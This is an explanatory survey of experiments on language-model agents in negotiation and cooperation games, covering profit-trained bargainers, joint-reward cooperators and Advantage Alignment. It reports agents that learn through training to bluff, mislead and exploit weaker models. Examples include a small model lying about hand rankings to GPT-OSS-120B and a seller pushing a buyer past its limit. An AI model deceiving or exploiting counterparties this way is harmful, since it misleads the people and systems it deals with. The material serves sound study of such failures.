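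The trained buyer did the opposite of reciprocating. It took 91% of the surplus from the seller that begged and about 30% from the seller that refused to concede. These sellers were the same model with different personas, so their earnings can be compared. The unyielding seller earned 0.28 on average from the trained buyer, nearly twice as much as the neutral seller and four times as much as the begging one. With GPT-5.4 as the buyer, the unyielding seller earned 0.04 and the neutral seller 0.52.

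A seller therefore has a strong reason to compromise with GPT-5.4 and a reason to hold out against the trained buyer. Nobody trained a seller to exploit the frozen buyer, but such a seller would probably learn stubbornness early. Against the unyielding seller, the trained buyer did better than GPT-5.4 because it closed six times as many deals, though on somewhat worse terms per deal. The researchers call this resilience, but it looks more like a willingness to concede when nothing else works.

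### Whether pleading still works

An older experiment suggests that a begging seller should do well. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a platform on which language models split money, trade resources, and buy and sell goods. An agent that pretended to be desperate improved its payoff by 20% against a standard GPT-4. In one message, a GPT-4 buyer feigning desperation said it was "in such a bind", asked for a lower price and promised to be forever grateful. Abuse could also work. In one example, an agent that was offered $50 out of $100 mocked the offer, and its partner raised it to $60.

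Begging did much less for the Qwen seller in 2026. GPT-5.4 kept 43% of the surplus per deal with the begging seller and 44% with the neutral one, so begging hardly changed the price. The researchers blame "artificial empathy" for the weak results of general-purpose models with the begging seller, but GPT-5.4 did almost as badly when the seller didn't beg. Against the trained buyer, begging roughly halved the seller's earnings, from 0.15 to 0.07.

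The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that newer models no longer give in to pleading. Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-4 to play the desperate side, whereas the begging seller in the other experiment was a smaller model that often gave away its position even without a persona. A stronger model might plead without conceding on price.

### Less honest bargainers

The trained buyer bluffed about its budget, but its reward could not show whether profit training makes agents less honest. *Used Car Salesbots?* measured this directly. In its bargaining game, the buyer and the seller each submit a price and a message at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise, they try again for a few rounds. The goods were cheap items such as rice and soap, and there was always a price at which both sides would profit. The researchers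 varied whether each side knew the other's price limit. GPT-5.2 scored each agent's honesty from 0, for outright lies about its own price limit, to 4, for openness even against the agent's own interest.

Before any training, five models bargained against copies of themselves, and in all five the agent with more information did worse. GPT-5.2 sellers got 33% of the surplus when only they knew the other side's limit, and 62% when only the buyers did. Uninformed agents often opened with offers the other side could never have accepted, then conceded a lot but still finished ahead. Informed agents made misleading claims but gave way on price, perhaps because they could see that a deal was available.

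The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, with a reward equal to its own share of the surplus and zero for no deal. They used two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and CISPO. In one set of runs only the buyer learned, in another only the seller did, and the other side stayed untrained. Under the information conditions used in training, the results were as follows:

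- Buyer training lowered the average price by about 45% of the surplus with either algorithm, and the buyer's honesty score fell by about 0.35.
- Seller training with GRPO raised the price by 35% of the surplus. The seller's honesty fell by 0.44 and the deal rate by 13 percentage points.
- Seller training with CISPO raised the price by 47% of the surplus. Honesty fell by 0.72 and the deal rate by 28 points.

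After the CISPO training, the average deal price was slightly above the buyer's limit, the most it should have paid. The price is the midpoint of the two offers, and the seller's offer cannot exceed the buyer's, so the price can exceed the buyer's limit only if the buyer bids above it. The seller had learned to push a weak buyer past that limit, and a simple check on the buyer's bids would have prevented the loss.

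The fall in honesty is harder to interpret, because some of it may be the judge's reaction to greedy offers. In a published example, a trained seller of salt asks for "a fair price that benefits both parties" and demands $7.00, though it could accept $4.52. It makes no claim about its limit, and the untrained model's messages are just as bland. The judge still gave the trained seller 0, the score for an outright lie, and the untrained one 2. A second judge, Zhipu's GLM 5.2, ranked the experiments in nearly the same order, but it could share this tendency. In the only human check, one of the researchers rated 20 negotiations.

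Removing the messages gives evidence that does not depend on a judge. The CISPO-trained buyer got prices well below the midpoint from a seller who did not know the buyer's limit, but it lost this advantage without messages. The GRPO-trained buyer kept its advantage without them, so training had not always taught the buyer to rely on messages. The CISPO-trained seller's deal rate fell from 63% to 2.5% when it could no longer send messages, apparently because its polite phrases had helped persuade the other side to accept extreme prices.

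Profit training did not consistently make agents harder to fool. Trained sellers became less trusting of what buyers told them, but trained buyers became slightly more trusting when neither side knew the other's limit.

### When both sides train for profit

In a third set of runs, a single set of trained weights played both buyer and seller. The price moved towards the seller in most conditions, although two equally capable bargainers might be expected to settle near the middle. The shift was clearest under CISPO training when only the buyer knew the other side's limit. In completed deals, the seller's share of the surplus rose from about 69% in the untrained model's self-play to about 87% after training. Counting failed deals, sellers gained 15 percentage points of the available surplus and buyers lost 22, so the total realised by both sides fell from 90% to 83%.

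This resembles what happens in social dilemmas, where agents that learn only from their own reward tend to settle on mutual defection. The damage here was smaller because a seller who demands too much loses the sale. Prices did not always shift in sellers' favour, and barely changed when only the seller was informed. The researchers do not explain why sellers benefited more than buyers.

The study also tested the trained agents on goods worth up to $10,000, and the price effects went in the same direction. The results show that training agents for profit can help them exploit a known weak partner and can leave two trained agents with less to share. The partners were always the untrained Qwen3-8B or trained copies, so the study doesn't show how such an agent would fare with an unfamiliar partner.

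### Opening high and then conceding

The tournament by Bergemann and colleagues compares a broader range of bargaining styles, although none of its five models was trained specifically for the task. Every model received the same prompt, which included advice on opening offers and concessions. The table shows each model's share of the surplus in completed deals and its deal rate when a mutually profitable price existed, averaged over all opponents. DeepSeek's deal rates are approximate.

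| Model | Share as buyer | Deals as buyer | Share as seller | Deals as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 94% | 49.6% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

OpenAI's o3 got both the best terms and the most deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, giving up an average of 55% of its remaining surplus per round. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than any other. Among sellers, Gemini-2.5-Pro conceded the slowest and had the lowest deal rate. In the MIT competition, other agents routinely walked away from an agent with ruthless instructions.

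Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as price discrimination, charging each customer as much as they will pay. A high opening price leaves the seller room to find the price at which the buyer stops resisting. This fits o3's larger gains from soft buyers, although a weaker model that copied o3's opening price might lose the sale.

The bargaining pressure also produced bad deals. In some negotiations, no price suited both sides, so any deal meant a loss for at least one of them. With o3 as the buyer, sellers accepted a price below their own limit in 5% of these cases, compared with at most 0.4% for any other buyer. GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3, and a copy of o3 never did. An agent whose partner bargains this hard therefore needs a firm limit as well as a good concession strategy.

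### Training that cancelled itself out

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself, then trained by reinforcement learning with GPT-4.1 as their only opponent. After each stage, the researchers tested them with GPT-4.1 and with o3-mini, which was not used in training.

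Imitation made the models tougher bargainers. The 8-billion-parameter buyer's share of the surplus rose from 22.4% to 40.8% against GPT-4.1, and from 11.2% to 36.1% against o3-mini. The improvement against o3-mini suggests that the buyer had learned a way to bargain that works against different opponents. The buyer also reached a deal more often, up from barely half the time.

The larger model had been a competent seller, and the same training reduced its earnings. Its deal rate with GPT-4.1 fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Counting failed negotiations, its average share of the available surplus fell from about 38% to at most 34%. The 34% figure assumes that its share per deal was at the top of the range that Bergemann and colleagues report for sellers after imitation. A developer who looked only at completed deals would have considered the training a success.

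Reinforcement learning then reversed most of these changes. The larger seller again closed 99% of its deals with GPT-4.1, and its share returned to 40.2%, close to its original 39.4%. The smaller buyer's share fell back to 20.4%. As a seller, the smaller model also became more likely to accept a loss when no price was profitable for both sides. It did so in 0.25% of these negotiations with o3-mini after imitation and in 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

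Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which gave the agent its share of the surplus for an acceptable deal and zero both for walking away and for accepting a loss. Training therefore didn't teach the agent to prefer walking away to accepting a loss. This explains the losses and fits the results for the larger seller, which earned more overall once it closed more deals. It does not explain why the smaller buyer's earnings fell. That buyer earned about 28% of the available surplus on average after imitation, but after reinforcement learning it could have earned no more than 20.4% even by closing every deal.

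The 30-billion-parameter buyer also received zero for failed negotiations, yet it became much tougher. Bergemann and colleagues' reward included up to 1.5 points for correct formatting and consistent offers, but at most 1 point for surplus, so formatting and consistency may have shaped the smaller buyer's training more than price did. The 30-billion-parameter buyer also lost a full point whenever it offered more than its budget, which taught it to stay within its limit. Bergemann and colleagues' reward did not teach this.

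### Making conflict less costly

The training methods so far change how much an agent demands. An agent that demands less becomes easier to exploit, and two agents that both demand more are more likely to fail to agree. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, proposes keeping the demands the same and reducing the damage when they are incompatible. It would do this through safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The agents do not have to agree on what is fair or give up bargaining power.

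In the Center's example, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. System A demands half of the influence over those values. System B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Their demands add up to more than 100%, so B sets off the device. Under a safe Pareto improvement, both make the same demands, but each also commits to a fallback if those demands clash: it will try to take over without using a doomsday device, provided the other has made the same commitment. The resulting fight harms both systems less than the device would have.

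The choice of fallback can determine whether A gains by refusing B's demand. Suppose, for illustration, that the device leaves both systems with nothing, while a fight without it leaves A with 10 points on average and B with 40. Both do better under the fallback than with the device, but A would do better still by accepting B's demand, which leaves it with 20. If the fight left A with 30 points instead, A would do better by refusing. B would then have less bargaining power than before and a good reason to reject the arrangement.

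The Center cites a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues that addresses this problem. Under this result, agents can each have reason to take part if the fallback never gives either of them more than it would get by conceding completely. Each agent must also check how the other would have behaved without the arrangement, and the result depends on assumptions about how agents expect non-participants to behave. The Center wants to find out whether weaker conditions would be enough.

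Safe Pareto improvements would not protect a conciliatory agent from a bad price. They preserve bargaining power, so a buyer who concedes too quickly remains as exploitable as before. They also depend on commitments that the other side can trust, and the agents in the bargaining experiments above had no way to make any.

The Center plans to test whether current models make mistakes that could rule out such arrangements. Its tests will look for models that

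- recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives,
- fail to suggest a safe Pareto improvement when one is clearly advisable,
- misunderstand the concept or reason badly about the other side's incentives,
- make a high-stakes decision without first looking for relevant information, despite having the time and tools to do so.

The tests will start with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. The Center also wants to see whether models do better when their prompt explains the idea. Its researchers say that current models mostly reason poorly about these concepts, but this is an informal impression.

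The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but isn't confident enough to leave the matter to them. One obstacle is that an agent may fear that others will demand more once conflict is less harmful. Another is that agents may prefer different fallbacks and end up bargaining over those instead. Early decisions could also remove the option. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, a sensible precaution against misalignment. But some safe Pareto improvements require a system to adopt a surrogate goal, a new goal that it cares about slightly more than its original one, so that others will threaten the new goal instead. The rule would prevent this if a war had cut the system off from every human who could approve the change.

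## Agents trained on the joint reward meet greedy agents

Profit training leaves an agent indifferent to what its partner earns. A developer who wants a conciliatory agent can instead train it on the joint reward, the sum of what both sides earn. Tennant and colleagues did this with their welfare reward, but they tested the resulting agent only with a random partner. Piche and colleagues trained agents on the joint reward in a game with conversation, then paired them with greedy agents, which take as much as they can each round. The trained agents earned nearly the maximum with each other and about a third of that with greedy partners.

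### Ten coins and two private hands

The game, Trust-and-Split, lasts ten rounds. In each round, two players divide ten coins:

1. Each player receives a private hand: rock, paper or scissors. The two hands always differ, so one beats the other.
2. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the better hand and 1 point to the player with the worse hand. Neither player knows the other's hand, so neither knows yet what a coin is worth to it.
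3. Each player sends one message. The players take turns going first from round to round.
4. Both players simultaneously propose how many coins to keep for themselves, from 0 to 10.
5. The game divides the coins, then reveals both hands and both proposals before the next round.

If the proposals add up to ten or less, each player gets what it asked for. If they add up to more, the game divides the coins in proportion to the proposals. A player who asks for *p* coins while the other asks for *q* receives

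10 × *p* / max(10, *p* + *q*).

For example, a player who asks for 10 coins when the other asks for 5 gets 6.7. The rule comes from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), which used it in a similar game without messages. That game was adapted from an older bargaining game in which players who failed to agree got nothing. Under the split rule, every round gives the players a result to learn from. Without the maximum in the formula, two players who each asked for one coin would get as much as two who each asked for ten.

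In any single round, a player gets more coins by asking for more, whatever the other player does. But a player with the worse hand gains little this way and greatly lowers the other player's score. Suppose the player with the better hand asks for all ten coins. If the other player asks for none, the first earns 100 points. If the other also asks for ten, they get five coins each, which lowers the first player's score to 50 and raises the second's from 0 to 5.

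An ideal cooperator tells the truth about its hand, asks for all ten coins when its hand is better and asks for none when it is worse. A greedy agent always asks for ten. Each player has the better hand half the time on average, which gives these payoffs per round:

- Between two ideal cooperators, one earns 100 and the other 0, so they average 50 each.
- Between two greedy agents, one earns 50 and the other 5, so they average 27.5 each.
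- With a greedy partner, an ideal cooperator earns 50 with the better hand and 0 with the worse, an average of 25. The greedy agent earns 100 and 5, an average of 52.5.

The payoffs have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma. A greedy agent earns 2.5 points more per round than a cooperator would against either kind of partner. But when both agents are greedy, each earns 22.5 points less than when both cooperate.

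### Comparing games with the same hands

Piche and colleagues trained their agents with a method they call multi-agent GRPO. Bergemann and colleagues also used GRPO (group-relative policy optimisation) for their two small bargainers. In basic GRPO, a model answers the same prompt several times, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. This comparison helps to separate good choices from luck, because a high score in one round of Trust-and-Split may only mean that the agent had the better hand.

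Longer games make the comparison harder. To judge a proposal in round six, the basic method would have to replay the game several times from the same first five rounds. Doing this for every round would make the number of games grow exponentially. Piche and colleagues instead use the same sequence of hands for a group of games. For each round, they add up what an agent earned from that point on and subtract the average for the other games in the group.

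Suppose an agent plays four games with the same hands and earns 300, 260, 240 and 200 points from round three onwards. The other three games average 233 points, so the agent's round-three message and proposal in the first game get a credit of +67 and become more likely. Its round-three message and proposal in the last game get −67 and become less likely. In Trust-and-Split, the method also discounts future points by 4% per round.

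Training uses self-play, with one set of weights playing both sides under different prompts. The developer chooses whether each agent's credit depends on its own points (own reward) or on both players' points added together (joint reward).

### Own reward made every model greedy

Piche and colleagues trained four open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The training games were Trust-and-Split, the iterated prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels for the actions, and Split No-Comm, in which the players divide hats, books and balls without messages and each can see what the items are worth to the other.

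When trained on their own reward, all the models ended up greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, their payoffs started above the payoff for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy agents before becoming greedy. Llama and Gemma started with low payoffs and went straight to greedy play.

By the end of training on Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands and then each asked for all ten coins. Lying would have gained them nothing, because the other agent asked for ten no matter what they said. A tester who read only the messages would have found these agents honest and might have expected them to share.

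Short-sightedness may explain the selfish agents of Tennant and colleagues, but it cannot explain this result, because the credit for each proposal included later rounds. Looking ahead gives an agent a reason to cooperate only if its partner would respond to greed, and a copy that has not learned to retaliate would not. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) describes a related obstacle. Even if both agents can remember the previous round, constant defection by both is still an equilibrium. In the simplest repeated prisoner's dilemma, learning agents can be more likely to reach this equilibrium than one that sustains cooperation.

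### Cooperators that do well only with each other

The agents trained on the joint reward cooperated almost perfectly with copies of themselves. Piche and colleagues used these agents as test partners instead of a script. The table compares their average payoffs per round with those of ideal players.

| Pair | Ideal payoffs | Observed payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Two joint-reward agents | 50 each | 49.9 each |
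| Two own-reward agents | 27.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Joint-reward agent, then own-reward agent | 25, 52.5 | 17.5, 50.6 |

With a greedy partner, the trained cooperator earned 7.5 points less than an ideal cooperator would have. Piche and colleagues do not explain this gap. The cooperator also earned 10 points less than it would have by being greedy itself.

The greedy agent earned 50.6 points per round with the cooperator, only 0.7 more than the 49.9 a second cooperator would have earned in its place. Its greed reduced its partner's earnings by 32.4 points per round. The agent had learned to be greedy by playing copies of itself and had not been trained to exploit this partner's weaknesses. An agent trained against the frozen cooperator might have done better, but not by much, because a player can average at most 55 points, and only if its partner gives away every coin in every round.

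Duque and colleagues had already found the same pattern in small neural networks that could not use language. Networks trained on the joint reward earned a lot together but never learned to stop cooperating with greedy networks, which exploited them. The failure therefore does not depend on anything specific to language models, such as a habit of politeness.

### Why copies do not teach retaliation

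Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that training two agents on the joint reward is equivalent to training one "super-agent" that controls both players. Such an agent does not need to deter itself from taking too much. Once both copies cooperate reliably, neither takes coins that the other values more, so they no longer encounter greedy moves in training that they could learn to respond to.

Greedy proposals do occur earlier in training, before the copies have learned to cooperate, but the joint reward then favours giving in, as the welfare reward did in the prisoner's dilemma. If one player always asks for ten coins, the two players together earn 77.5 points per round when the other cooperates and 55 when it retaliates. Adding greedy partners to the training would therefore not solve the problem unless those partners became more cooperative in response to retaliation. To vary the partners,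 Piche and colleagues had the agents play some games against earlier versions of themselves, but this made no noticeable difference with either reward.

Very little retaliation would be enough to make greed unprofitable in Trust-and-Split. Suppose an agent always cooperates with cooperators, but asks for ten coins in a fraction *r* of its rounds with a greedy partner. The greedy partner then earns an average of

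52.5 × (1 − *r*) + 27.5 × *r* = 52.5 − 25*r*

points per round, compared with 50 for cooperating. Greed stops paying once *r* is above one tenth. With the conventional payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, the agent would have to retaliate in more than half of the rounds.

In other games, a greedy partner has much more to gain from an unconditional cooperator. Lerer and Peysakhovich used the game Coins, in which two players move around a five-by-five board. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Agents trained on the joint reward picked up only coins of their own colour and earned 68 points each, while selfishly trained agents picked up every coin and earned 2 each.

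In Coins, a cooperator paired with a selfish agent earned 58 points less than a selfish agent would have in its place, and the selfish agent earned 41 points more than it would have by cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich then froze the cooperator and trained a new selfish agent against it, and the new agent learned to exploit it. This tests a joint-reward agent's exploitability more directly than the pairing in Trust-and-Split does, although the agents were small networks in a game without language.

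### Strangers who share the goal

A joint-reward agent can also do badly with partners who aren't trying to exploit it. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, 2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to divide books, hats and balls with a copy of itself. Each side knew only what the items were worth to itself. The two sides exchanged messages, then submitted private proposals, and scored only if the proposals matched. In each of ten training rounds, the model played 500 games, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the dialogues that scored above average.

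One version of the model trained with its own points as the reward, and another with the joint total. Both then played with people recruited online, who had the same kind of goal as the model. A deal counts as efficient if neither side could have done better without the other doing worse. The table shows results after the last round of training.

| Training reward | Agreement with copies | Agreement with people | Efficient deals with copies | Efficient deals with people |
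|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 96.4% | 76.5% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Joint points | 91.0% | 64.0% | 89.6% | 38.0% |

Both versions reached agreement less often with people than with copies of themselves. Liao and colleagues attribute part of this drop to human error. But the joint-reward model's agreements with people were also less likely to be efficient: 59% were, compared with about 98% of its agreements with copies. The own-reward model's agreements showed no such decline in efficiency.

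Training still raised the joint-reward model's average score with people from 4.6 points to a peak of 11.6. The score began to fall before the tenth round, as more practice with copies of itself made the model a worse partner for people. People were not exploiting the model, since in the joint version they gained nothing by taking items worth more to it. These failures came from misunderstanding, so retaliation would not have helped.

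### A small model misleads a larger one

Most users will send an ordinary model to negotiate, not one trained on the joint reward. The tests by Piche and colleagues that pit learned exploiters against models not trained for the game are therefore more practical evidence. They froze GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and trained the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B against it on own reward in Trust-and-Split, in three runs with different random seeds. Qwen began to outscore GPT-OSS after about 50 training steps of 64 games each, or roughly 3,200 games. Each full run took about 56 hours on a single H100 GPU.

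The smaller model learned to lie about which hand was better. For example, when it held scissors against rock, it would say that scissors beats rock and propose to keep most of the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted both the false claims and the proposals. It surely knew the rules of rock-paper-scissors, but in a published example it used its reasoning for arithmetic and did not consider that its partner might be lying.

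The lie misleads the larger model about what the coins are worth to it. If the model holds rock but believes that scissors is better, it thinks each coin is worth 1 point to itself and 10 to its partner, so a cooperative agent gives up the coins. If it gives up all ten, it loses the 50 points it would have earned had both sides asked for everything, and the liar earns 10 points instead of 5.

This trick works only on an agent that is willing to give up coins. A greedy agent asks for ten whatever it believes about its hand, so no message can mislead it into asking for less. This is also why the own-reward agents had no reason to lie to their copies but did have a reason to lie to GPT-OSS-120B. The profit-trained buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* similarly bluffed about its budget to an untrained seller.

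Piche and colleagues ran the same kind of training against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI. The learner did poorly at first, began to exploit the model after about 150 steps, and steadily widened the gap. It again misstated the ranking of the hands, and GPT-5 nano accepted the claim. The researchers ran this experiment only once, because OpenAI limits how fast customers can query the model and the run cost about $300. The longer delay is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 nano is harder to exploit than GPT-OSS-120B.

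Both frozen models ran at low reasoning effort, and with more reasoning they might have checked the ranking of the hands. The rewards also do not show how much of the gap came from lying, because an agent that always asks for ten coins already does well against a cooperative partner. Blocking the exploiter's messages, as *Used Car Salesbots?* did with its trained bargainers, would help to separate the effect of lying from that of greedy demands.

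Trust-and-Split is also only one game, and Piche and colleagues themselves call the result a "toy exploit". Players cannot walk away from the game, so a greedy player always gets some coins.

Newer models may not cooperate enough for this kind of exploitation to work. In *CoopEval* (2026), every model tested defected throughout in social dilemmas that had no added mechanisms to support cooperation, whether the model was large or small and whether or not it reasoned step by step. But the production models that Huynh and colleagues tested in the same year kept contributing to a shared pool, even when playing with partners who gave nothing. How much a model cooperates seems to depend on the game and the prompt, so neither result shows how a current model would do in Trust-and-Split.

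A developer could stop the lie that fooled GPT-OSS-120B with a few lines of code that rank the two hands. The exploiter could then lie about its own hand instead. It speaks second in every other round, after an honest partner has named its hand, so it can claim the hand that beats its partner's. The partner cannot check this claim until the game reveals the hands, after it has made its proposal. The exploiter loses nothing by lying unless the partner asks for more coins in later rounds.

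## Advantage Alignment: training an agent to cooperate and retaliate

Joint-reward training always credits an agent for helping its partner, even a partner that takes everything. Piche and colleagues tried to keep the cooperation and add retaliation by making this credit depend on how earlier rounds went for the agent. They used Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues had developed for small neural networks. In most training runs, it produced language agents that cooperated with copies of themselves and lost little to greedy partners.

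### How the credit works

An advantage is the difference between what a player earns after a particular move and what it would earn on average from the same situation. An advantage of +2 means that the player earned 2 points more than average. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a move more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Advantage Alignment uses both players' advantages. With *A*ₜ for the agent's advantage in round *t* and *B*ₜ for the partner's, the agent's move in that round gets

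credit = *A*ₜ + *β* × *γ* × (*γA*ₜ₋₁ + *γ*²*A*ₜ₋₂ + …) × *B*ₜ.

- *A*ₜ is the ordinary selfish credit. If *β* is 0, nothing else remains, and the method is the own-reward training that made every model greedy.
- The sum in brackets is a record of how well the agent did in earlier rounds. The discount *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, gives recent rounds more weight.
- *B*ₜ is positive if the current round went better than usual for the partner and negative if it went worse.
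- *β* sets how much the second part counts.

Suppose *γ* is 0.9, *β* is 1, and a friendly move is worth +0.5 to the agent and +1 to the partner. If the agent's advantage one round earlier was −2, the sum in brackets is −1.8 and the credit is 0.5 + 0.9 × (−1.8) × 1 = −1.12. Training then makes the friendly move less likely, even though the move benefited both players. If the earlier advantage was +2, the credit is +2.12 and the move becomes more likely. Joint-reward training in effect adds the two players' advantages, which would give +1.5 in both cases.

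The same calculation for other moves shows what the rule teaches:

| Move | Worth to agent, then partner | Credit after a bad round (−2) | Credit after a good round (+2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | +0.5, +1 | −1.12 | +2.12 |
| Generous at own cost | −0.5, +1 | −2.12 | +1.12 |
| Greedy | +0.5, −1 | +2.12 | −1.12 |
| Harmful at own cost | −0.5, −1 | +1.12 | −2.12 |

The agent learns to make sacrifices for its partner after a good round and to take from it after a bad one, even accepting losses for the chance to harm it.

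Forgiveness depends more on later gains than on the passage of time. If nothing else happened, the −2 would still discourage the friendly move twelve rounds later, and the games last only ten rounds. But if the agent has an advantage of +2 in the next round, the sum in brackets rises to +0.18 and the friendly move gets a credit of +0.66.

### From LOLA to Advantage Alignment

The formula follows from self-interest and does not require either player to care about the other. Duque and colleagues derive it from the assumptions that the partner learns to maximise its own reward and that it chooses a move more often the more it expects to earn from it. Suppose the partner does something in round 3 that helps the agent. The partner will learn to do this more often if it earns more afterwards, and the agent can raise those earnings by treating it well from round 4 onwards.

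Researchers call this approach opponent shaping. It began with LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. While an ordinary learner improves its strategy against the partner's current one, a LOLA agent calculates how the partner's next learning step will change the partner's strategy, then adjusts its own to do well against the updated one.

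Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a prisoner's dilemma where each player scores −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Two ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round, and two LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents had mostly learned tit-for-tat without being programmed to use it.

Foerster and colleagues also describe LOLA as a way to exploit an ordinary, or naive, learner. When a LOLA agent learned alongside a naive learner, it averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners did together, but the LOLA agent took more of the gain. *COLA* (2022) calls LOLA agents "arrogant" because they assume they can shape others without having to adapt to being shaped. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained language models to shape naive learners, including in exploitative settings. According to Piche and colleagues, such agents can steer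 their opponents into outcomes that leave them open to exploitation.

LOLA is also impractical for language models because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. It also requires the partner's parameters, or an estimate of them. In the game Coins, LOLA agents with access to those parameters picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for agents that had to estimate them.

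*LOQA* (2024) removed the need to simulate the partner's learning step. It instead uses the partner's expected return from each move, which the agent's own behaviour affects. Duque and colleagues simplified this further and proved that, under certain assumptions, LOLA and LOQA already multiplied the two players' advantages, though less directly.

### Adapting the method to language models

When the agent is a small network, a second network can estimate its advantages by predicting future rewards, but such predictors have often been unstable in language-model training. Piche and colleagues instead used the group baseline described earlier, which compares games with the same random hands or item values. They calculated each player's advantage in every round, combined the two advantages with the formula, and applied the resulting credit to every word the agent wrote in that round.

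Each advantage depends on rewards through the end of the game, so the record of past advantages also reflects later events. This probably makes it a noisier measure of the partner's behavior than the worked example suggests.

Training again used self-play. If all copies of the agent become greedy, it no longer encounters cooperation that it could learn to return. The researchers therefore kept a buffer of earlier versions of the agent. In each training game, the opponent was equally likely to be the current version or one from the buffer. Storing old versions takes little space because training changes only a small set of added weights, about 0.1% of the model's size.

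The buffer alone did not produce cooperation. In three runs, Piche and colleagues kept it but set *β* to 0, and the agents did not learn cooperative strategies.

The agents tend to become greedy if *β* is too small, but if it is too large, they can earn credit by making their own results worse, because a negative record multiplied by harm to the partner gives a positive number. This is the harmful move from the table above, and it would make an agent spiteful. The researchers tried three values and kept the smallest that reliably moved training away from greed: 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma, 1 for Split No-Comm and 2 for Trust-and-Split. A developer would presumably have to repeat this search for each new kind of negotiation.

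### Cross-play in three games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two trained agents averaged 2.96 points per round out of a possible 3. They had learned tit-for-tat. Against a partner that always defects, they cooperated in the first round and then defected.

Split No-Comm requires more judgement. In each round, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each hat, book or ball is worth either 1 or 10 points to a player, depending on its kind, and both players see all the values. The total value of the items is the same for both players, but they always value at least one kind differently. An unconditional cooperator asks for all the items that only it values highly, none of those that only its partner values highly, and half of the rest. A defector always asks for everything.

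The table shows average payoffs per round. The first two figures for Split No-Comm follow from the rules, and the other figures are observed results. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators are the joint-reward agents and the greedy agents are the own-reward agents.

| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
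| Cooperator, then greedy agent | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent, then greedy agent | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent, then cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

Advantage Alignment agents achieved 86% of the full cooperative payoff with each other in Split No-Comm and 83% in Trust-and-Split. They gave up some of the gains from cooperation, but greedy partners could take very little from them. In Split No-Comm, a greedy agent earned 141.7 with an unconditional cooperator and only 86.5 with an Advantage Alignment agent.

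The results with greedy partners are close to what tit-for-tat would produce. An agent that cooperates in the first round of Trust-and-Split and retaliates in the other nine would earn an average of 27.3, and its greedy partner would earn 30.0. The observed results were 26.2 and 30.0.

A greedy agent earns more than a cooperative one when its partner cooperates unconditionally, but it earned less when its partner was an Advantage Alignment agent. The greedy agent earned 86.5 compared with the cooperative agent's 102.7 in Split No-Comm, and 30.0 compared with 37.1 in Trust-and-Split.

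Published games show how the retaliation works. In Trust-and-Split, one agent's partner asked for all ten coins in round 6 despite having the worse hand, and the agent did the same in round 7. In round 8, the partner had the worse hand again and asked for nothing, and the agent reciprocated in round 9. In a game of Split No-Comm, an agent answered one defection with two of its own and then cooperated again. An early version of the paper described a harsher strategy for the same game, in which a single defection could end cooperation permanently. Such an agent would treat a partner who made one mistake much like a persistent defector.

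Piche and colleagues also tested the agents informally by playing with them, and found that the agents could cope with different ways of describing a hand. This matters because agents trained only with copies of themselves can come to depend on a private way of talking, as the joint-reward model of Liao and colleagues apparently did.

### An opponent trained to exploit the agent

Piche and colleagues also tested whether new agents could learn to exploit theirs. They froze the agents from six successful Trust-and-Split runs and trained a new agent against each, rewarding it only for its own points. The new agents learned to cooperate.

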